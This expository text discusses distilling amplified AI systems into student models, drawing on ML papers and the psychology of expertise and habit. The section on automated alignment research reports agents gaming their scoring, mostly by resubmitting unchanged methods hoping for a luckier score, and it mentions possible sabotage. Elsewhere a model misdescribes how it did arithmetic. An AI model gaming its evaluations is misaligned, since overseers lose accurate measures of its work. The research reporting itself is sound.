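The student models described so far mostly learned routines, such as multiplying or keeping count on a clock. An amplified system also reaches conclusions that could help with many later questions, such as a rule it worked out from its own mistakes. Engineers can keep such a conclusion as text in the model's prompt or train it into the model's *weights* (its parameters). Training it in fully benefits the next round only if the new model can reason with the conclusion, not just repeat it.

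### Learning by thinking

A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that she must not use a certain campus car park on Wednesdays, without realizing that she must avoid it today. Lombrozo uses this example in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* to introduce a puzzle. The driver learns something when she puts the two facts together, yet she has observed nothing new. By Dietterich's definition she has gained no knowledge, because the conclusion already followed from what she knew.

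Lombrozo answers that thinking makes the conclusion accessible. Once the driver has drawn it, she can turn the other way, warn a colleague, and allow ten minutes for the walk back to her car. Similarly, rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits leaves the number unchanged but makes it easier to see whether it is even.

Lombrozo reviews experiments in which researchers asked some students to explain material to themselves as they studied. These students learned more than the others, and their advantage was largest on problems that went beyond the material. But people cannot work out everything in advance. The possible conclusions are endless, people don't know which ones they will need, and an early error would spread to whatever they built on it.

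An amplified system can do some of this thinking ahead of time. A student model can then be trained on the results, but how much it gains depends on how well it can use knowledge stored in its weights.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts. One copy of the model was trained on the facts, while the other had all of them, or a large sample, in its prompt. Both then answered multiple-choice questions that required some inference.

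One set of facts came from the reversal curse experiments of Berglund and colleagues. The copy with the facts in its prompt almost always picked the right name for a description. The trained copy scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four names, because it always chose names that had followed descriptions during training. On simple syllogisms ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."), training produced scores somewhat above chance, but putting the information in the prompt produced much higher ones.

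The difference was smaller in a richer set of facts, a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. The trained model could answer some reversed questions, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave it another way to reach the answers. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" might connect eagles with birds when asked about eagles. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer the rest, and putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped.

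The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause. A plausible explanation is that when the facts are in the prompt, the model processes them together with the question, so it can work out the relation needed to answer it. Training happens before the question exists and changes only the predictions that the training text rewards.

Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having the model draw inferences from the facts before training. They asked it to rephrase and reverse single sentences, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the whole set of facts and asked for every consequence of one document. After training on the original facts plus these inferences, the model did nearly as well on the celebrity test as it did with the facts in the prompt, and it did better on many of the hierarchy tests.

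This is a small-scale round of amplification and distillation, and it fits Lombrozo's account, which the paper cites. The reversals were already implicit in the data, but the model could use them only after training on them explicitly. The success is less general than it may seem, because the instructions for single sentences included examples of reversals, and reversals were one of the things tested. The main experiments also used only one model and mostly nonsense words.

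### Context distillation step by step

With context distillation, nobody has to list the inferences. The engineers start with a text c, such as a page of instructions, and a question x. The teacher reads both c and x, while the student reads only x. One of them writes an answer y. For each token of y, both models compute probabilities given the answer so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Once the student has trained on many questions, the engineers can leave out c.

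Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token t and |y| is its length. The student now comes first in the divergence, whereas the teacher came first in the basic formula for distillation. The order matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to use either of two wordings, and the student always uses the first. With the student first, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. With the teacher first it is infinite, because the student gives no probability to a wording the teacher often uses. Putting the student first therefore lets it settle on one good answer instead of trying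 to cover them all.

In off-policy training the teacher writes y, and in on-policy training the student does. The choice affects which situations the student learns to handle.

### How copied answers go wrong

Suppose an answer has T tokens, and a student that has learned from its teacher's answers makes a mistake with probability ε at each token, as long as everything before it resembles the teacher's writing. After a mistake, the student is continuing a text unlike any in its training. In the worst case, every remaining token is then wrong too. A mistake at token t can spoil T − t + 1 tokens, so the expected number of wrong tokens is at most

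$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of T. If the student has also learned what to do after its own mistakes, and still errs with probability ε at each token, the expected number is only εT. With one mistake per thousand tokens, the two figures for a 100-token answer are about 5 and 0.1. For 200 tokens they are about 20 and 0.2.

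This is the standard argument in research on imitation learning, which trains machines to copy an expert. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) credits Ross and colleagues with showing in 2011 that such errors compound and that on-policy training avoids this. Quadratic growth in errors is a worst case, since language models often notice a mistake and recover. The problem disappears when the student answers in a single token, and it matters most when the student writes at length or acts over many steps, such as when defending a computer network.

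People who practise usually learn from their own attempts. A learner who only watched her driving instructor would never find out what to do after stalling on a hill, because the instructor doesn't stall. On-policy training likewise exposes a model to its own mistakes. It also gives more detailed feedback than most human practice, because the teacher model evaluates every token, while a person often learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

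Practice of this kind helps only if the attempts are good enough to correct. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, compare a weak student model to someone who attends a tutorial without having gone to the class. Such a model may copy superficial patterns from the corrections and drift into incoherent text, where the teacher can no longer help it. When they first trained weak models on the teacher's answers for long enough, on-policy training substantially improved the models' results on competition mathematics. The tutorial comparison is only an illustration, but instruction also comes before practice in Fitts's stages.

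A better teacher did not always produce a better student. A student with 1.5 billion parameters gained a lot from a teacher of its own size but little from a larger one with higher scores. Hong and colleagues found that the smaller teacher's strongest corrections were more often about how to manage the reasoning, such as how to begin a sentence, while the larger teacher's were more often about technical details.

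### Training in lessons from experience

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model can absorb lessons from its own work. The model attempted 30 problems, wrote a few general lessons after each, and collected them in a list. It never saw the correct answers to the mathematics problems, but in the games it could see what its moves did. The researchers then used the list as c, and did the same with instructions from another project for answering medical questions and classifying harmful text.

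| Task and model | Without the text | Text in the prompt | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% |
| Medical instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Safety instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

In every row, the trained students did better without the text than the original model did with it. Ye and colleagues point out that the students had practised on problems the original model never saw, so the text alone does not explain the gain. The differences between on-policy and off-policy training are less certain. They saved each model every two training steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are. On FrozenLake,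 results also varied more between lists of lessons than between the two methods.

The lessons had to be general. Putting lists of lessons in the prompt raised the model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.1% to 77.4%, while putting in its raw earlier solutions lowered it to 70.5%. A lesson could also help even if it was not quite accurate. One from FrozenLake wrongly describes the holes in the ice as walls, but a player who follows it would still try to avoid them. Lombrozo similarly argues that people can benefit from explaining something even if their explanation is false.

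Lessons from Qwen3-8B could lower the accuracy of smaller models that read them in their prompts, but the same models improved when Qwen3-8B read the lessons and acted as their teacher.

### Learning the news

Shenfeld and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can use facts it has absorbed. They used Wikipedia articles about 2025 natural disasters, which happened after Qwen2.5-7B's original training. Some test questions were about facts in the articles. Others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. In their version of context distillation, the teacher's prompt contains a demonstration or a source text chosen for each question, and the student writes the answers it trains on.

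| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about the articles | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The largest improvement came from replacing the articles with questions and answers about them. Lampinen and colleagues also found that their model did better when it trained on facts in several worked-out forms. On-policy distillation then removed most of the remaining gap. The indirect questions require the model to recall facts from an unfamiliar starting point and sometimes combine facts from several articles. They do not require a long argument, so the 98% result is good evidence that the model had connected the facts but weaker evidence that it could reason further from them.

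In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With on-policy distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained directly on the demonstrations lost much of each skill once it started on the next. This is encouraging for a scheme that trains in rounds.

The method depends on how well the teacher can use its prompt. On science questions, on-policy distillation scored lower than direct training for a model with 3 billion parameters, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. It also took about four times as long. Students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." although they had no text, because they were copying a teacher that had information they lacked.

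### What the model forgets

In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to reduce the damage that training on one subject does to a model's other abilities and to make on-policy training more efficient.

They found that much of on-policy training is wasted. When asked about a company's marketing team, a student model without access to the company's internal memo starts with a generic description. A teacher model with the memo would have started with who leads the team, but when it has to continue the student's text, its predictions mostly match the student's. On science questions, the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions was 17 times smaller beyond the 512th token than between the fifth and eighth tokens.

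In the mixed method, the student writes by default, but the teacher writes the next token when their next-token probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold. The student still trains on every token. In one experiment, the teacher wrote up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end. Across three sets of questions, the mixed method needed 38% to 69% fewer training tokens than on-policy training, and its accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points lower and sometimes slightly higher.

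To measure forgetting, Talaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and tested it on six general benchmarks. The last two columns separate IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, from the other five.

| Training | Chemistry accuracy | Change on all six benchmarks | Change on IFEval | Change on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | – | – | – |
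| Off-policy | 65.0% | −6.6 points | −25.9 | −2.8 |
| On-policy | 71.0% | −4.5 points | −23.4 | −0.7 |
| Mixed | 73.5% | −1.4 points | −6.1 | −0.5 |

Judging by the average scores, the mixed method seems to preserve general ability much better than on-policy training does, but almost all of the difference comes from IFEval. On the other five benchmarks the two methods score nearly the same, and both do better than off-policy training. The researchers also chose this model because it forgets easily. Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model, showed little forgetting with any method.

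A larger comparison also found that on-policy training sometimes taught models less. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. On two of the tasks, the new rule contradicted what the models already did. One required arithmetic in base nine without stating the base, and the other rotated the compass by 90 degrees. On these tasks, models learned much more from answers the teacher had written than from their own, with almost no additional forgetting. Who wrote the answers mattered less on the other three tasks.

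A likely reason is that a student model that still calculates in base ten writes few answers in which a correction towards base nine makes sense. On-policy training keeps a model close to what it already does, which protects old skills but makes it slower to learn a rule that conflicts with them. If an amplified system concludes that the current model is wrong about something basic, that model's own attempts may be the wrong starting point for training.

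Zuin and colleagues also tested ordinary training on the reference answers. It usually taught the new task best, but it caused more forgetting than most forms of self-distillation that taught the task equally well.

### Keeping the lesson as text

Engineers can avoid this kind of forgetting by not changing the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where one system can store what another has learned: the model's weights, reusable files such as instructions and tools, and the surrounding program that controls when to call the model and check its work. A common kind of file is a written skill, a short set of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with example code.

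*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written skills, likens these skills to procedural memory in ACT-R. They describe procedures, but the model has to read the instructions and work out what they require in each case. In Anderson's terms, the model is interpreting declarative knowledge, so a written skill is more like the learner driver's list of instructions than the experienced driver's habits. Written skills also have the safety advantage that Anderson saw in starting with facts.

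*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written skills can replace a model's reasoning before each action. The researchers ran models on 35 to 50 training tasks in each of four areas. Claude Sonnet 5 then analysed the records and wrote 40 to 130 lines of advice, at a cost of one to three dollars per area. The researchers added the advice to the prompt of a model with its reasoning switched off. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on new tasks.

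| Task | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, with the written skill | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% |

The skills recovered 55% of the gain from reasoning on telecom tasks, 68% on spreadsheets and more than 100% on the other two, using about a quarter to a third of the output tokens. The retail percentage means little because reasoning had raised the score by only 2.5 points, or one task in 40.

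One household task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without advice, the model skipped the cooling and then looked around 20 times in a row. The same model completed the task when it was advised that words such as "cool" and "clean" are instructions to do something to the object first.

Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on telecom and spreadsheet tasks to details that differ every time, such as which phone line has the fault or what the customer has just switched off. No fixed advice can cover these, so the model still has to reason about each case. The retail skill lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 60.0% to 55.8%, perhaps because the extra rules restricted a model that was already doing well. The researchers produced each skill only once. A different model wrote the skills, so the gains do not show that a model can improve itself this way.

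Models can do worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 professional tasks. Skills from human contributors raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills first and then use only those. Compared with having no skills, success fell by 8.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human skills had raised it by 18 to 25 points in the same combinations.

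Li and colleagues found several causes in the records. Sometimes the model never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes it followed confidently worded but wrong advice. The survey by Jiang and colleagues reports a much smaller loss of 1.3 points, but from an earlier version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that changes to the tasks make scores from different versions hard to compare.

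SkillsBench may have differed from the successful experiments mainly in how much evidence the models had. Claude Sonnet 5 could study dozens of attempts and their results, and see which mistakes kept recurring. The models in SkillsBench wrote their advice before they tried the task. An amplified system that records lessons without checking them against results could fail in the same way, whether engineers keep the lessons as text or train them into the weights.

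Even good written skills help only if the model uses them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped when agents had to decide which skills to load, and dropped further when irrelevant skills were mixed in. Length also matters, since in SkillsBench short skills raised success by 19 points and exhaustive ones by less than one. A lesson trained into the weights takes up no space in the prompt, and the model doesn't have to find it first.

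Engineers can also put lessons in the prompt first and train them into the weights later. In a second version of their experiment, Ye and colleagues tested each list of lessons this way on 1,000 new mathematics problems and distilled only the best. The trained model reached 80.9%, compared with 79.7% when they chose lists at random. The difference is small, but testing lessons as text first also helps keep bad ones out of the weights.

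## When fast judgment can be trusted

Ye and colleagues could test their lists of lessons before distilling them because they had a set of problems with known answers. But often nobody can check a fast judgment when it is made, and a student model that no longer writes out its steps leaves no reasoning to inspect. Psychologists have faced the same problem with human experts, and for decades two groups seemed to disagree about when to trust an expert's immediate impression.

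### Fire commanders and clinical psychologists

Researchers in *naturalistic decision making* study experienced people at work. In 1986 Gary Klein and two colleagues published a study of how fire crew commanders make good decisions without time to compare options. Klein's team had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one.

Klein's explanation is the *recognition-primed decision* model. A commander looks at a burning building and recognizes the kind of fire from patterns she has learned over ten years or more. The pattern brings a plausible action to mind, and she imagines carrying it out in this building. If she foresees a problem, she adjusts the plan. She tests the next most plausible action in the same way only if she can't easily fix the first. She gives the order for the first plan that seems likely to work.

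This combines a fast step with a slow one, much as AlphaGo Zero's network proposes moves and its search tests them. A student model that answers directly has no separate step to test its answer.

The other group, to which Daniel Kahneman belonged, studies *heuristics and biases*, the mental shortcuts people use and the errors these cause. Its doubts about experts go back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. In almost every study, a simple statistical formula was more accurate, even though it used only part of the information the people had. A review published in 2000 covered 136 such comparisons and was less one-sided. The formulas did better in 63, the experts did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference.

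The disagreement came partly from different standards. Klein's field usually identifies experts by their colleagues' opinion and measures other professionals against the most successful experts. Meehl measured professionals against a formula, which can outperform even a psychologist who is among the best in the field.

### A regular environment and good feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein report that they had expected to disagree about many things but, after several years of discussion, found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds the expert of stored information that supplies the answer. This requires an environment with cues worth recognizing and a chance for the expert to learn them.

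They call the first condition *validity*, meaning how reliably the available cues relate to outcomes. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some early signs. A trader predicting a share price has much less to go on, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Political experts whom Philip Tetlock studied for about 15 years made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. A valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play reliably improves their chances.

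The second condition is long practice with quick, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands in between, he infected them. Each new case then seemed to confirm his intuition.

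Both conditions can hold for one part of a person's job but not another. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. The expert and the people who rely on her can find it hard to tell where her skill ends.

These conditions can be hard to apply. For example, before Tetlock's study, it was not obvious that political experts would fail. But the conditions direct attention to how an expert learned, which outsiders can investigate, instead of to how sure she sounds.

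### Confidence and explanations

Kahneman had learned to distrust confidence in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt certain he could tell how well the man would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He named this the *illusion of validity*.

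Kahneman and Klein explain that people become confident when their information fits together, regardless of its quality. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure. Larrick and Feiler (2015) note in their review *Expertise in Decision Making* that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

Experts' explanations are not much more reliable. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but they could not tell researchers how. The researchers, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, then took them through particular cases in detail and found a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the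 findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Such interviews do not measure accuracy, because nurses probably remember their correct calls better than their false alarms.

These nurses had a real skill but couldn't explain it, and experts can also explain their skills wrongly. According to Larrick and Feiler, researchers who build computer models of expert judgment have to combine several methods because experts' own descriptions are often incomplete or inaccurate. Writing the cues down can also change their effect. In one experiment they describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a written list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph in their usual way.

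Language models also misdescribe their own methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a stored fact about the last digits. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schoolbooks teach. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process.

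A student model asked to justify a direct answer may therefore give a good argument that played no part in producing that answer. Unlike Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, engineers can examine a network's internal activity and change it to see what happens. For an ordinary deployed model, though, testing its answers against known results is usually much easier than tracing how it reached them.

### Copies that beat the original

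A model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist saw the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to each psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test the formulas.

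In 25 of 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. The improvement was usually small:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula copied from one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula copied from that average | 0.33 |
| Formula based on actual diagnoses | 0.44 |

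The copies also did well on patients not used to build them. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the formulas still won 72% of the comparisons.

People are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on two days, and these variations can only make his ratings less accurate. The formula captures his usual policy and applies it in the same way every time. Goldberg separated the effects with an equation from earlier research on judgment:

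$$r_{\text{psychologist}} = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{copy}} = G\,R_e.$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G measures how closely the formula copied from the psychologist agrees with that best sum, and $R_s$ measures how closely he follows the copied formula. C measures how far his departures from it match real patterns that a weighted sum misses.

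For the average psychologist, G was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, so the copy's accuracy was 0.31. The psychologist's departures from his own formula ($R_s$ was 0.77) lowered his accuracy by about 0.07, but some of them were justified (C was 0.08), which restored a little under 0.05. The copy was more accurate than he was because removing his random errors helped more than removing his justified departures hurt.

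The averaged ratings support this explanation. Averaging 29 people's ratings already removes most of the random variation, so a copy of the average should have little left to improve. The copy did slightly worse than the average.

The copy keeps any mistake that the expert makes consistently. Even the formula copied from all 29 psychologists together reached only 0.33, while one based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44. The psychologists gave some of the scores the wrong weight, and a method that learns only from their ratings cannot correct those weights.

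In general, suppose a teacher's answer to a numerical question is the true value plus a systematic error b and a random error with variance σ². A student that learns the teacher's average answer removes only the random part:

$$\text{teacher's mean squared error} = b^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{student's} \approx b^2.$$

If b is 3 and σ is 4, the error falls from 25 to 9, and more examples from the same teacher cannot reduce it further. Asking several teachers helps only if their systematic errors differ.

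A network does not get this benefit automatically. Goldberg's formulas had only 11 weights, too few to reproduce hundreds of chance errors. Even so, when he fitted them to 33 of the 200 patients from one hospital or clinic, they won only 62% of comparisons on the others, compared with 97% when he used 66 patients. A large network has enough parameters to memorize its teacher's mistakes, so it needs many examples of each pattern, or training that stops before it memorizes those mistakes.

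With those precautions, networks can also surpass their teachers. The students of Yu and colleagues did so on several tasks, partly because a consistency check had removed many of the teacher's mistakes. A more extreme case comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, who had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

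$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score after training on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}.$$

If the teacher scored 60% and training on correct answers gave 80%, a student with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 would score 79.4%. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after a combined 800 hours of research.

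The weak-to-strong result only partly resembles Goldberg's. His formulas contained no information about psychiatry before he fitted them, whereas a strong model may already have the ability that the weak teacher's answers are meant to bring out. The weak-to-strong result also does not show that removing random errors caused the gain. Calculating the PGR requires correct answers, so the agents had an outside standard for choosing among training methods, even though the student did not train on those answers.

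### Feedback from the world or from a teacher

Board games meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The position contains everything a player needs to know, and each game ends with a clear result. These are good reasons to trust AlphaGo Zero's immediate evaluation of an ordinary position.

In iterated amplification, the student also gets quick and plentiful feedback, but this feedback measures only how closely the student's answers match those of the amplified system. The student can therefore meet both conditions for predicting the amplified system's answers without meeting them for making judgments about the world.

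Later rounds may make such a failure harder to notice. As training removes random errors, the answers become more consistent. In people, this kind of consistency produces unjustified confidence. The new student then helps produce the next teacher's answers. If both have the same systematic error, their agreement looks like confirmation, somewhat as the physician's patients seemed to confirm his diagnoses.

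So the prospects depend on the kind of question, as they do for auditors. Engineers can often find out later whether a login really was an attack, and could use such cases to correct the amplified system. Christiano and colleagues used the example of designing a transit system, where the results take years to appear and depend on much besides the design. Some sub-questions of a large question, such as how many passengers a line carries, may have checkable answers. Checking them would reduce errors in those answers but would not reveal a mistake in how the person divided the question.

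### Alignment research with and without a measure

Two studies from August 2026 show the difference that feedback may make in *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and revealing private information.

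For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, received a score on three to five tests and tried again. The score measured how far the method had moved the model from its untrained behaviour towards perfect behaviour. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

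For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas addressed seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' method covered 85% of the distance, compared with 20% for the human idea, according to Anthropic. The agents' best methods also reduced all ten failures on a held-out test and worked on larger models.

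The comparison favours the agents in two ways, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods would look about five points better than it was. The agents' method also succeeded on the unseen test, so the gains were not just luck, but the size of the lead over the human ideas is uncertain. The study is better evidence of what agents can do with repeated feedback than of whether agents or humans have better first ideas.

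The feedback also had to be broad. When the agents tried to improve the score on a single test, their methods did not carry over to other tests. A monitor found that agents had cheated on the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the second study, tested models on a task with no such score, judging which of two proposals for safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

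Researchers working alone agreed with one another on only 53% of choices, hardly more than chance. Among ratings made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but mainly after a colleague had questioned the judgment, and the samples were small. The discussions revealed some simple causes of disagreement, such as one researcher misreading the proposal, which happened in 17% of cases.

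Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's ratings differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and all the others scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

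Some of Fable 5's errors were systematic. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, but the judges were told not to focus on how well it answered the question. The model agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on these same-question pairs. The models had apparently favored the proposal that answered the question more closely over the one with better research. A student model trained on many such verdicts would learn the same preference, and averaging more verdicts would not remove it.

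General ability does not seem to be enough for this task. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but the other leading models did not improve as reliably.

*TASTE* uses other people's opinions as its standard, and those could be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information for a considered opinion. The researchers' intuitions deserve limited trust too under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was good and never learns what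 the rejected one would have produced.

The two studies fit the idea that outcomes make the difference, but they do not isolate that effect because they differ in more than the quality of the feedback. In one, agents had two days to invent methods, while in the other, models compared short texts. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results.

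*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on questions for which nobody has a good test could fail even if a solution existed and the AI systems were not trying to sabotage the research. The work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect, and developers would wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Distilling that work into a student model would make it faster to produce, but agreement between the student and its teacher would not reveal the errors.

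## Habits that persist after the goal changes

A fast answer that has been right for years can become wrong when people's goals change. Someone who stops to think can take the new goal into account, but someone who responds automatically may keep doing what used to work. Psychologists developed a test for this difference in experiments with rats.

### The devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and also gave them another food without their having to work for it. They then gave some rats an aversion to the pellets by making them ill after they ate them, and gave other rats an aversion to the other food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered anything. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. Pressing had never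 given them a pellet they disliked, so they must have remembered what it produced.

This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*. An action is *goal-directed* if it depends on knowing what it produces and on wanting that outcome now. A *habit* is a trained action that continues even after its outcome has lost its value. In later experiments, rats with much longer training kept pressing for pellets they would have refused to eat.

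Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice worked for one flavour of a drink and could drink either that flavour or another for 45 minutes before each test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

Habit formation depends on more than the number of repetitions. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats in his laboratory can form a habit after about 360 rewards if they are free to press a lever at any time. Rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards. About half of those tones had brought no pellet. When every tone brought at least one, a habit formed. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to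 an action once they can predict its result. Predictability is not the whole explanation, though, because when the signal was a lever sliding into the cage, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable.

### Stored values and computed values

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) offers an explanation for why a brain would keep a method that ignores what the animal wants. It describes two ways of working out what an action is worth. The animal can plan, which means thinking through what the action leads to, step by step, and valuing the result. Or it can *cache*, which means storing a single number for the action that summarizes how much reward has followed it. The number contains no information about which reward that was.

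Suppose that pressing a lever has a stored value of 1, and the food then becomes worthless. Planning reaches the food, finds that it is now worth 0, and gives the lever a value of 0 before the rat has pressed it again. A cached value V changes only through new experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, each press that brings a reward r changes it by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.1\,(r - V).$$

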